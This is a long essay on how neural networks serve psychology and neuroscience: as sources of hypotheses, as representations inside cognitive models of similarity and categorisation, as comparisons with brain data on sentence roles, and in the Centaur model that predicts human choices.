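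Green also thinks that running a network isn't an experiment. Its output follows by arithmetic from its starting weights, training rule and data, so it could not have turned out differently. This is true, but it is a weak objection to exploration. A weather forecast also follows by arithmetic from equations and measurements, and forecasters still have to run the program to learn the result. They do the empirical part when they compare the forecast with the actual weather, as psychologists do when they test people.

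His first objection is better, because we can't assume that a finding about a network is true of people. Researchers who use networks for exploration don't assume this, but they still have to choose which findings to follow up, so they need some other reason to expect that those findings will often be true of people too.

In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Mark Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories, which summarise experimental results, from explanatory theories, which derive those results from a few concepts that have independent support. He argued that networks can give psychology explanatory theories because the same small set of principles about learning and representation applies to reading, memory and much else. A theory of reading would combine these principles with facts specific to reading, such as how English is spelled.

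For example, people read common words faster than rare ones, and they are slower to read words like "pint" that break the usual pattern, especially if the words are rare. In a network, both effects come from practice. Each encounter with "mint" changes the network's connections in ways that also help it read "hint" and "tint" but make "pint" harder. Only common exceptions get enough practice of their own to overcome this.

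Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replies to an earlier version of Green's criticism. His main point is that the theory is in the claims scientists make, not in the network's units and connections, where Green was looking for it. "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models", and a network is more like an experimental subject that a scientist learns from and then writes about. Goldsmith reports that Seidenberg and McClelland made some of their theoretical claims about reading before they built their model, while others emerged as they worked with it.

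McCloskey's comparison suits today's large pretrained networks better than Seidenberg's account does. Engineers chose how to train language models with a useful product in mind, not a theory of how people understand sentences. Toneva makes a similar observation when she proposes treating such networks as model organisms. A traditional computational model starts from a hypothesis about a mechanism, but nobody designed the mechanisms in a pretrained network, so researchers have to identify them before they can use them to learn about the brain.

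Toneva's proposal also includes a partial answer to Green. If a network has too little in common with the brain, researchers can try to make it more similar. Her group takes a pretrained language model and trains it further on recordings of brain activity from people doing natural activities, such as listening to an audiobook. She calls this brain-tuning. The tuned models can predict brain activity in new people listening to new stories, and their predictions rely on more than word length, which had misled researchers before. According to Toneva, the models also pick up features of speech that nobody has identified yet, and researchers could examine them to form hypotheses about how the auditory cortex works.

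Researchers can tune a network on brain data before studying it, much as biologists breed mice to have a human disease before studying the disease. But the network's resemblance to the brain is then less surprising, since it has learned from that data. Before "features that nobody has identified" can become hypotheses, someone has to say what they are, and preferably predict how people will respond to sounds with and without them.

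### Turning weights into hypotheses

Researchers often treat tools for interpreting networks as a remedy for opacity. Zednik and Boelsen think these tools also contribute to exploration, separately from the networks themselves. They distinguish the learning algorithm, which is the procedure for adjusting the weights, from the learned algorithm, which is whatever the trained network does to get from an input to an output. The people who build a network choose only the learning algorithm. The learned algorithm might be something that no psychologist has thought of, but it is hidden in a great many weights.

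Cognitive scientists have no general method for coming up with hypotheses about algorithms. Zednik and Boelsen describe cognitive modelling as something of a "dark art", and they hope that interpretation tools can make part of it more systematic. One technique is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to a network's behaviour. Suppose a network predicts which of two flats people will rent. A surrogate might be two rules: reject any flat more than an hour from work, then take the cheaper one. If the rules match the network's predictions in 95 of 100 new cases, a psychologist has a hypothesis about how people choose, and can test it by offering people a very cheap flat that is 65 minutes away.

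The surrogate could be wrong in two ways. People may not choose as the network does, or the network may not use the surrogate's rules. For example, the network could weigh distance against price in a complicated way that usually gives the same answer as the rules. Even then, the rules could accurately describe people, but the network would have contributed less to that finding.

Other tools generate changes to an input that would alter a network's output. Zednik and Boelsen imagine applying one to Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. In their example, the predicted risk of type 2 diabetes drops when a patient both loses weight and no longer has sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. This would give doctors a more specific hypothesis to investigate than excess weight alone, which many people have without ever developing the disease. It would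 not prove that the combination matters, because the network might be wrong about diabetes.

The argument's main example from cognitive science is a 2016 study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues. They showed people 118 photographs of objects and recorded their brain activity with two methods, one that located the activity precisely and one that timed it precisely. They also ran the photographs through a network trained to categorise objects. For each of the 6,903 possible pairs of photographs, they calculated how different the two patterns of activity were in each layer of the network, in each part of the brain and at each moment of the brain's response. They could then check whether the pairs that differed most in a given layer also differed most in a given part of the brain.

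This method, representational similarity analysis, does not require matching units with neurons. The order of the network's layers roughly followed the order of processing in the brain. The match also extended into the parietal cortex, which researchers associate more with locating objects and acting on them than with recognising them. Cichy and colleagues took this as new evidence that the parietal cortex helps to categorise objects.

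That is a good example of exploration, but not quite of what Zednik and Boelsen promise. The analysis compares which photographs two systems treat as similar, and two systems can match on this even if they go through different steps. The study therefore produced a hypothesis that is much more about where categorisation happens in the brain than about the algorithm.

### If anything can inspire a theory

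The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Scientists get ideas from dreams, conversations and mistakes, but they judge an idea by its evidence, not its origin. Inspiring a good idea also doesn't make something worth studying scientifically. Why, then, should a network get any scientific credit if all it did was give somebody an idea?

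One answer is that a source of ideas deserves credit if its ideas succeed more often than those from other sources. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. If 2 of the 20 survive when they come from reading and hunches, and 6 survive when they come from a network, the network deserves credit that the snake does not. If the numbers are the same, the network added expense without producing better hypotheses. Researchers could also compare hypotheses from networks that predict people well with those from networks that predict them badly. That would test the second premise's assumption that better predictors are better places to look for ideas.

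Unlike Kekulé's dream of a snake, a network can be changed and tested again after it has suggested an idea. When Plaut and Shallice followed up the work on deep dyslexia in 1993, they changed how the units were connected, how the network learned and how they tested it after damage. The pattern of errors hardly changed. They concluded that the errors didn't depend on those details and probably came from the network's tendency to settle into familiar meanings. This was a much better hypothesis than that a damaged network makes mistakes similar to those of patients.

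This reply is convincing but limited, because it makes the case for networks depend on success rates that are hard to measure. Researchers publish hypotheses that worked far more often than those that didn't, and they seldom record where an idea came from.

### Theory before modelling

Some psychologists think that exploration with networks gets things in the wrong order. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (2021), Guest and Martin say that a scientist should start with a theory in words, turn it into a formal specification, such as a set of equations, and then implement it as a program. They compare explanation to a quantity that depends on the route taken, such as the effort a climber spends reaching a given height. In their view, a model that fits the data explains them only if its makers went through all three steps.

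They use pizza to illustrate the benefits of writing a theory down and running it. Most people know the formula for the area of a circle, yet many are surprised that one 18-inch pizza contains more food than two 12-inch pizzas. The large pizza has an area of π × 9² = 254 square inches, and the two smaller ones have a combined area of 2 × π × 6² = 226 square inches. People who have never done the calculation may be relying, without realising it, on a different model in which two pizzas are more than one. Writing the theory down and running it exposes such mistakes. A psychologist who starts with a trained network has a program that runs but doesn't implement a written theory, so there is no theory to correct.

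Coltheart made a similar complaint about the smaller networks of the 1990s. Psychologists want to know a system's functional architecture, such as whether it reads by one route or two. Coltheart argued that this architecture "must precede the construction of the model", because a trained network's architecture is hard to discover and may depend on arbitrary choices. Plaut and McClelland looked for units in their reading network that specialised in exceptions like "pint", and found none. But they had given the network only 100 hidden units to learn roughly 700 exceptions, so it couldn't have assigned a unit to each exception even if people read that way.

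Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They want artificial intelligence to go back to providing tools for building theories, such as formal models and proofs. They also argue that nobody can produce a system with human-like cognition by training it on human data, because the resources required grow impossibly fast as the range of situations widens. They call existing networks "decoys" that distort our picture of ourselves. Van Rooij and Guest have since extended the argument to science, and hold that theory-building is also intractable, so nobody can automate it.

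If we read Guest and Martin's requirement as a rule about explanation, it is compatible with exploration. Cichy and Kaiser don't claim that an exploratory network explains anything. Once a network has suggested a hypothesis, a psychologist can state it in words, turn it into equations, implement it and test it, which covers every stage that Guest and Martin ask for. Their pizza example also gives exploration some support, since it shows that people can learn something unexpected from running a program.

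Researchers can address Coltheart's worry about arbitrary choices by varying those choices, as Plaut and Shallice did with their damaged network. This takes more work than training a single network, but the worry is a reason to explore carefully rather than not at all.

The argument from intractability also applies to unaided theorists. If no efficient procedure can reliably find good theories, people don't have one either, as van Rooij and Guest accept. They say that scientists can only propose theories, many of them badly wrong, and analyse them rigorously. If so, a network may be as good a source of proposals as any other. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that proposed a new theory of how people combine several pieces of information in a decision. The theory's distinctive predictions held up in a preregistered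 study with new participants.

The objection is still partly right, because researchers exploring with networks need some theory before they begin, if only to recognise an interesting result. Toneva's group recognised that a prediction was misleading because neuroscientists already knew a lot about the auditory cortex. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) adds a philosophical reason to bring theory in early. It argues that a generic network does not represent its target as scientific models do, but can come to do so if scientists use theory to constrain its architecture. A psychologist could still get an idea from a generic network, but would have more reason to take the idea seriously if the network's design already reflected something known about people.

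### Looking in the wrong place

If networks differ systematically from people, they could repeatedly mislead researchers in the same way. Coltheart gives a possible example. In his experience, which he calls extremely limited, trained networks spread information about each word over many units, even when a solution with one unit per word exists. If people do store words separately, researchers who took their ideas from such networks would keep reaching the wrong conclusion, and the agreement among the networks would make that conclusion seem well supported.

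Tests on people offer some protection because they should rule out wrong hypotheses, but they can only rule out hypotheses that somebody has proposed. If every network spreads its knowledge over many units, researchers who rely on networks may never think of the alternative, and so never test it. The best protection is to keep using other sources of ideas, including networks trained by different methods and handwritten models.

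Defenders of networks also make a more ambitious reply, that the failures of networks can help researchers develop theories. In a 2022 preprint of their paper, Doerig and colleagues discuss the tiny changes to a picture that fool networks but not people, and treat such failures as "signposts". They argue that the network must lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, and that researchers now know to look for it. Golan and colleagues argued much the same in their exchange with Bowers and colleagues. Some critics instead conclude from these failures that networks are false as models of vision and that researchers should give them up.

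This is sensible advice about any one failure, but if every failure is treated only as a guide to what to try next, no result could ever count against networks, as Guest and Martin's complaint about double standards implies. The defenders need to say what results would change their minds.

### Judging a research programme

Doerig and colleagues take their answer from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. A theory makes predictions only with the help of other assumptions, so the logic of a failed test is as follows:

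If a theory *T* and auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ together imply a prediction *O*, and *O* is false, then *T* or at least one of the assumptions is false.

When Uranus deviated from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, astronomers blamed an assumption about how many planets there were, and soon discovered Neptune. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, they tried the same solution and named the missing planet Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's. The logic was the same in both cases, but only the first adjustment led to a discovery.

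Lakatos judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly, surrounded by a belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and revise. It is progressive if the revisions keep leading to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only repair old failures.

Doerig and colleagues define the core as the belief that brain science needs complex models whose computations are spread over many parts, and that networks are a suitable language for expressing them. The belt contains hypotheses about particular designs, training data, objectives and learning rules. For example, networks in which information flows only forwards could not reproduce how activity in the visual system changes over time. When researchers added feedback connections, the new networks better matched both this activity and people's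 reaction times.

By this standard, the popular practice of fitting a ready-made network to brain data doesn't count as part of Doerig and colleagues' programme unless it tests a biological hypothesis. Around 2014, the networks that were best at labelling photographs were also the best at predicting brain activity, so researchers could test engineers' latest network without having a hypothesis. Doerig and colleagues call this "computational opportunism" and say it no longer works, since by 2023 newer and more capable networks were matching the brain less well.

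Doerig and colleagues call their programme "highly progressive". Since they are judging their own field, their examples are worth checking against Lakatos's standard. The best example is a 2020 study by Pinglei Bao and colleagues of the inferior temporal cortex in monkeys. Researchers had found areas there that respond to faces or bodies, but large parts had no known speciality. The team arranged objects in a space according to how a network trained on object categories represented them. This arrangement placed the face and body areas on the same map, and it allowed the team to make a new and correct prediction about what neurons in one of the unexplained regions would respond to.

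Other examples are weaker. A theory of how children learn the meanings of words and categories, derived from the mathematics of simple networks, reproduces many facts that psychologists already knew. By Lakatos's standard, it should also predict new ones. Another network led to the new prediction that attention adjusts neurons in early visual areas according to their effect on later areas, and not simply according to the stimulus each neuron responds to most. Doerig and colleagues do not present this prediction as confirmed. Their examples also concern the brain more often than thought or decision-making, so even judged favorably, they would not settle whether networks are good starting points for theories in psychology.

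The clearest sign that the programme had failed would be a long period in which networks predicted people's behaviour better and better while the hypotheses researchers drew from them kept failing in new experiments. Another bad sign would be if the successful hypotheses were ones that psychologists already held, or could have found in the same data with a simple graph. The programme would also have the same problem as the astronomers who went looking for Vulcan if each mismatch between networks and people led to a new component that fixed only that mismatch.

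Lakatos didn't say how long to wait before giving up on a programme, and his critic Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard never requires anyone to stop. A programme that looks exhausted may recover. Many researchers had lost interest in networks by the 1970s, but networks became popular again in the mid-1980s. Psychologists can still use the standard to compare programmes over the same period. They can count how many new, confirmed predictions about people came from studying networks and how many came from theorists working without them.

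## Representations: using what a network has learned inside a psychological theory

A psychologist can also use a network for one part of a theory and write the rest by hand. Many cognitive models have a gap that a network could fill. For example, a theory of categorisation might be that people identify an animal by comparing it with animals they remember. To predict what people will call the animal in a particular photograph, a model based on this theory needs a list of numbers that describes the photograph, which the theory doesn't provide.

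Psychologists have usually represented stimuli as numbers in one of two ways. Some use artificial stimuli, such as coloured shapes, which vary in so few respects that the experimenter already knows the numbers. Others ask people how similar the stimuli are and work out positions that would produce those ratings. The second method works only for stimuli that people have already rated, and 120 pictures form 7,140 pairs. A network trained to label photographs produces a list of numbers for any photograph, including those nobody has rated.

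### Reweighting a network's features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested how well such lists match people's sense of similarity. (Joshua Peterson also led the later study of risky choice.) They modelled the similarity of images *i* and *j* as a weighted sum:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *w*₁*f*ᵢ₁*f*ⱼ₁ + *w*₂*f*ᵢ₂*f*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ᵢₙ*f*ⱼₙ

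Here *f*ᵢ₁ is the activity of the network's first unit when it processes image *i*, and *w*₁ is the weight given to that unit. Setting every weight to 1 gives the network's raw similarity. Fitting the weights to people's ratings changes how much each unit counts, but not the network itself.

Suppose a made-up network has only two features, one for a cat-like shape and one for stripes:

| Picture | Cat-like shape | Stripes |
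|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 2 |
| House cat | 2 | 1 |
| Clownfish | 1 | 3 |

The raw similarity of the tiger and the cat is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, while that of the tiger and the clownfish is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9. By this measure, a tiger is more like a clownfish than like a cat. People disagree, on average rating the tiger and the cat 8 out of 10 for similarity and the tiger and the clownfish 4.5. To match these ratings, the weights must satisfy 6*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 8 and 3*w*₁ + 6*w*₂ = 4.5. The solution is *w*₁ = 1.3 and *w*₂ = 0.1, so stripes hardly count. For the remaining pair, the cat and the clownfish, these weights predict 1.3 × 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 2.9. If people rate that pair at 3, the weights have closely predicted a held-out rating, though this is an easy test because both pictures had already appeared in the pairs used for fitting.

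The real study used six sets of 120 photographs. More than 1,200 people rated pairs within each set, giving 428,400 ratings in total. The best features came from the last hidden layer of a network called VGG, which has 4,096 units there. The researchers fitted the weights by ridge regression, as in the studies of brain activity. The table shows the percentage of variance in people's ratings that the model explained:

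| Photographs | Raw features | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reweighted, tested on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58 | 84 | 74 |
| Automobiles | 51 | 79 | 58 |
| Fruits | 27 | 53 | 36 |
| Furniture | 19 | 67 | 35 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 52 | 35 |
| Various | 37 | 72 | 54 |

Reweighting helped in every set, but the gains were much smaller on new pictures. For automobiles, most of the improvement disappeared. The weights also transferred badly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to fruits explained only 14 per cent of the variance for animals, far less than the raw features did. Peterson and colleagues expected this, since photographs of fruit provide little information about units that matter for animals. They also report that when they left out one set and fitted weights to the other five, the weights explained between 53 and 63 per cent of the variance. These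 figures are hard to interpret, because the one with fruits left out is higher than the score of weights fitted to fruits.

A second experiment provides better evidence that the weights had captured something about people. The researchers applied them to new photographs, had a computer sort these into groups by similarity, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the reweighted similarities more easily than groups based on the raw ones, even though the weights had not been fitted to this task.

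When the researchers arranged the animals by similarity, people's ratings produced clear clusters and a sensible family tree. The raw features produced neither, but the reweighted features produced both. Consistent with this, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found that networks were no better at explaining similarity judgements than models based on categories. Some of what the weights add may therefore be a rule psychologists could have written down, that people consider two things more alike if they belong to the same category.

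### Prototypes, exemplars and photographs

Similarity is also an ingredient in theories of categorisation, which psychologists have argued about since the 1970s. According to prototype models, people compare a new object with the average member of each category. According to exemplar models, they compare it with every member they remember and add up the similarities. In either case, the probability that somebody calls the object a cat is

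P(cat) = *S*(cat)^γ / [*S*(cat)^γ + *S*(dog)^γ + …]

where *S* is the object's similarity to a category and γ controls how consistently people choose the most similar one.

Exemplar models have mostly done better in laboratory experiments, because people can learn categories with awkward boundaries. Suppose someone remembers two cats, which score 1 and 9 on some feature, and two dogs, which score 4 and 6. Both averages are 5, so a prototype model can't separate cats from dogs, but an exemplar model can. If similarity is e^−*d*, where *d* is the distance between two scores, a new animal that scores 2 has a similarity of e^−1 + e^−7 = 0.37 to the cats and e^−2 + e^−4 = 0.15 to the dogs. With γ at 1, the model predicts a 71 per cent chance that the person will call it a cat.

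Almost all of this evidence came from simple artificial stimuli. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) tested whether the result holds for photographs. They had 2,570 people sort small, blurry pictures into ten categories, such as bird, ship and truck, and collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 pictures. Because the blur made people disagree about some pictures, the models could be tested on how well they predicted that disagreement as well as the right answer.

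The team ran both kinds of cognitive model on five descriptions of the pictures: the raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of local features, and the units of three networks, one of which had learned without category labels. The choice of description affected the predictions much more than the choice of cognitive model. The cognitive models predicted people well only when they used descriptions from the two networks trained with labels. They then also predicted people better than those networks' own classifications did, mainly for pictures that people disagreed about.

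Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, unlike in most laboratory studies. The 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, claimed that prototype models did better, but the published version claims only that the two are comparable.

The number of features seems to be part of the reason. In the example with cats and dogs, a second feature that differed between them, such as snout length, would separate the two averages and allow the prototype model to work. With hundreds of features, the averages nearly always differ on at least one. In the team's simulations, exemplar models did better when categories were complex, with few features and many training examples. With many features and many examples, the two kinds of model did equally well.

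Prototype models may have done about as well as exemplar models for a less interesting reason. A network trained with labels learns features that let a simple boundary separate the categories, and prototype models need simple boundaries. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models on pixels and hand-designed features. That is only slightly reassuring, because neither kind of model predicted people's behavior well with those representations.

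The study therefore doesn't show that people use prototypes, but it does give psychologists a reason to doubt that a well-known laboratory result applies outside the laboratory. They couldn't have tested whether it does without a way to describe thousands of photographs.

### Models that take in the same stimuli as people

Researchers have since applied the approach beyond photographs. The review *Cognitive Modeling With Representations From Large-Scale Digital Data* describes studies of memory search, decision making and conceptual knowledge that use a network's lists of numbers as stand-ins for people's mental representations.

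Frank and Goodman (2026), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, call current AI models "stimulus-computable", meaning they can operate on stimuli similar to the ones people experience. They see this as a key difference from the AI models that cognitive scientists used in the past. They think the most exciting opportunity is to use AI models as cognitive models in their own right, rather than only borrowing their features for a hand-written model. This would involve training the models on about as much input as a person receives and testing them with careful experiments. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes a similar case for models that solve the problems people face outside the laboratory, and argues that researchers can then work out a simpler account of how the models do it.

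In many psychological theories, the theorist chooses how to describe the stimulus and can choose a description that suits the theory. Stimulus computability removes this weakness, but a network can still represent a picture quite differently from the way a person does.

### Where the theory lies

If a hand-written model predicts people well only when it runs on a network's features, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the theory. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) defines a mechanism as entities together with the activities that change them. In a prototype model of photographs, the entities are the pictures' representations and the category averages, and the activity is comparing them. Psychologists wrote the comparison rule, but the representations came from training, and Battleday's results suggest that they account for most of the model's predictive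 accuracy.

The line between representation and process is also less clear than it seems. Peterson and colleagues suggest that their weights are like attention, in that people have certain features available and count some of them more than others. That would make the weights part of the process. But if no weight is negative, multiplying each feature by the square root of its weight gives the same similarities without any weights. In the earlier example, the tiger's features change from (3, 2) to (3.42, 0.63) and the cat's from (2, 1) to (2.28, 0.32), and the sum of the products is still 8. On this description, stripes count for little because their values in people's representations are small, not because people ignore them.

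Similarity ratings from a single task can't distinguish these two theories, but a further experiment could. People could rate the same pictures twice, first by how the objects look and then by what they are for. If the weights represent attention, the same network features should predict both sets of ratings, with different weights for each. If the second task required different features altogether, that would count against the attention theory.

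Shah and colleagues set a similar standard for large pretrained networks. They argue that a network is more relevant to explanation if it predicts people's responses to stimuli designed to test a specific hypothesis, and if researchers can interpret its representations and processes as proposals about mechanisms. They add that a match between people and one network shows at most that something is possible.

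### Similar geometry for different reasons

A system's representational geometry is the pattern of similarities among its representations. Radoslaw Cichy's team compared geometries to match a network's layers with areas of the brain. Such comparisons are limited because two systems can share a geometry and have no features in common.

Suppose one system describes objects by whether they are alive and whether they are manufactured, and another by whether they have a feathery texture and whether they have straight edges. Both represent a robin as (1, 0), a sparrow as (1, 0) and a lorry as (0, 1), so their geometries are identical. But they would differ on a feather duster, which is (0, 1) in the first system, next to the lorry, and (1, 0) in the second, next to the birds. Bowers and colleagues object to the usual benchmarks because ordinary photographs may not include objects that distinguish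 such systems.

There is also a mathematical reason why similarities alone cannot determine the features. Rotating all the points about the origin changes every feature but leaves the similarities the same. For example, a rotation can turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product of the two points is 0 before and after. To determine the features, researchers have to make further assumptions about what features are like.

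Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, made such assumptions to find out what lies behind the similarities. They used 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, and had VGG make the same kind of choice 20 million times. They looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict each set of choices, assuming that each object has only a few important properties and that no property counts negatively. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

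The two geometries correlated at 0.55, which many researchers would consider a respectable match. But people's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is, such as food or an animal, while many of the network's concerned how it looks or combined appearance with category. Even dimensions that seemed to correspond often didn't. For example, on the network's closest match to the human "animal" dimension, some animals scored very low, while cages and mesh scored high. The network made a fair number of the same choices as people but based them on different dimensions.

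The team had first examined the network's dimensions with saliency maps and other interpretation tools, which made the dimensions look coherent. The discrepancies became clear only when the team compared the network directly with people. A theory built on labels for a network's features could therefore be wrong even if the labels seem sensible.

Another way to label features is to train a second model to predict them from a language model's representations. If the second model can predict from the representation of "raven" that people will describe a raven as a bird, researchers may infer that the representation contains the feature "bird". Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Prediction is not Explanation*, using features that the representations couldn't contain.

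In one test, the researchers used people's ratings of about 530 words on 62 properties, such as brightness and taste. Predictions from the language model BERT had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. They then replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property, so that "sun" scored 3 for "bright". BERT's representations predicted these meaningless numbers almost as well, with a correlation of 0.71. In another test, they gave each noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score for predicting all the nouns' features fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

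These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the language model. Even when the team used the second table of features to predict itself, the score was only 0.27, so this kind of score could hardly have revealed much about BERT. A geometric measure, which checked how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours the predictions preserved, worked better. The real ratings scored 0.56 on it and the word lengths 0.30. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such methods can show which words a network represents as similar, but not which properties make them similar. Predictions of similarity, like those in the study of photographs, are therefore better supported than any claim about what the individual features mean.

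### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Language researchers can use pairs like this to distinguish a system that represents events from one that mostly represents words.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. People rated the sentence describing the same event as more similar to the original. In all four language models tested, the largest with 8 billion adjustable parameters, the representation of the sentence with reversed roles was more similar to that of the original. However, some of BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word influences the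 representation of another, did track who did what to whom.

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) reports a similar comparison with brain activity. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a scanner. The sentences came in six groups, each using largely the same words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, the team compared how similar the brain's responses were with how similar the sentences were in several models.

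Across all 5,778 pairs, an average of five language models did no better than a simple model that averages the meanings of a sentence's words and ignores their order. Most of these pairs have few words in common, so word meanings are enough to tell them apart. On the 918 pairs within groups, which were a harder test, the correlation with activity in the brain's language areas was −0.204 for the word-averaging model and −0.045 for the language models. A negative correlation means that sentences a model treats as more alike tend to produce less similar brain activity. A hybrid model that explicitly represents each word's role in the event reached 0.070.

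Representational similarity is easy to distort. In this study, sentence length was a confound, because pairs of long sentences produced similar brain activity whatever they meant. Two early layers of the language model Llama 3 matched brain activity better than its later layers, apparently because these two were also sensitive to a sentence's length and appearance. The differences between the main models remained when the researchers controlled for these factors.

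The result's implications for the language models are less clear. Fodor and colleagues also asked 502 people to rate the similarity of the sentences. Within the groups, the language models' correlation with these ratings was 0.661, almost as high as the hybrid model's 0.683. When the team asked GPT-4 for ratings directly, the correlation was 0.838. The human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data for the same pairs, so a poor match with brain activity is weak evidence that a model misrepresents what sentences mean to people. Fodor and colleagues stress that language models do encode roles, but argue that the models don't combine roles and word meanings into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does.

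Other brain studies suggest that word order has a modest influence on how well a model's representations match brain activity. Fairhall found, in 64 people, that representations of whole sentences captured brain activity 20 to 25 per cent better than representations of the same words in scrambled order. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) analysed recordings of three people listening to about 20 hours of stories. They attribute about 60 per cent of the explained variance to the meanings of words and 30 per cent to syntax and roles. A language model could therefore predict much of the brain's response to ordinary stories without representing events as people do.

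Researchers may also have been comparing the wrong parts of the models. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* compares brain activity with the operations of individual attention heads, and reports that different heads predict different regions. Since some heads track roles that a model's overall geometry barely reflects, attention heads are a promising source of hypotheses about process.

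The hybrid model in the word-order study combines a network with a psychological theory. GPT-4 labels the role of each word, and the model keeps a separate list of numbers for each role. The researchers supplied the idea that the brain keeps roles distinct, and they can state and test it without knowing how GPT-4 assigns the labels. Another model, which represents each sentence as a diagram of roles and relations, is based on much the same idea, and its correlation of 0.047 was not reliably lower than the hybrid model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the brain keeps track of roles than evidence about how it stores them.

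## Centaur: a predictor of behaviour put forward as a step towards a theory

Centaur is a single network that predicts people's choices in experiments on gambling, memory, categorisation, planning and much else. Nobody wrote a theory for any part of it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues nevertheless presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics have since tested whether Centaur is a general model of human behaviour, and whether such a model would bring psychologists closer to a theory.

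### Experiments as text

Psychologists usually write a separate model for each kind of experiment. Prospect theory, for example, describes choices between gambles but not how people learn or plan. To train one model on many experiments, Binz's team needed a common format for the data and chose English. They rewrote 160 published experiments by hand, with one document per participant. Each document contains the instructions, followed by a record of what the participant saw and did on every trial. In a slot-machine experiment, one line might state that the participant pressed L and got 84 points. The resulting collection, Psych-101, covers 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

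The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and left those weights alone. They added small sets of new weights, called adapters, to its layers. If a layer multiplies its input *X* by a table of weights *W*, the adapted layer computes

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

where α controls how much the adapter matters. *L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, *W* has about 67 million entries, while *L*₁ and *L*₂ together have 131,072. Over the whole model, the new weights amounted to 0.15 per cent of the old ones.

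Training changed only the adapters, based only on errors in predicting people's responses. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

### New people and new experiments

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and scored the models by average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101:

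| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it gave people's actual responses a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Among the experiments for which the team had a cognitive model, Centaur beat that model in all but one.

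But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. The team gave each model one set of parameter values for all participants, whereas Centaur could read a person's earlier choices and adapt to that person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from telling participants apart, as it did for Luo's networks in the Horizon Task.

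The planning task is known as the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes goes to the other one. There the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the planet it rarely visits, and finds treasure. A "model-free" player takes ship A again because it led to a reward. A "model-based" player switches to ship B because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psych-101 contains the spaceship story, but the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, so Centaur's predictions didn't depend on the original wording.

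The result with three slot machines is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the cognitive model, at 0.98, was hardly better than chance. The team had fitted the model's parameters to the Horizon Task, which has two machines, whereas Centaur's training data, Psych-101, also includes experiments with more than three. The logical reasoning test was further from the training data, since the team had deliberately left out all studies of logical reasoning. Centaur beat Llama on this test, but without a cognitive model for comparison it's hard to tell how good a score of 1.65 is.

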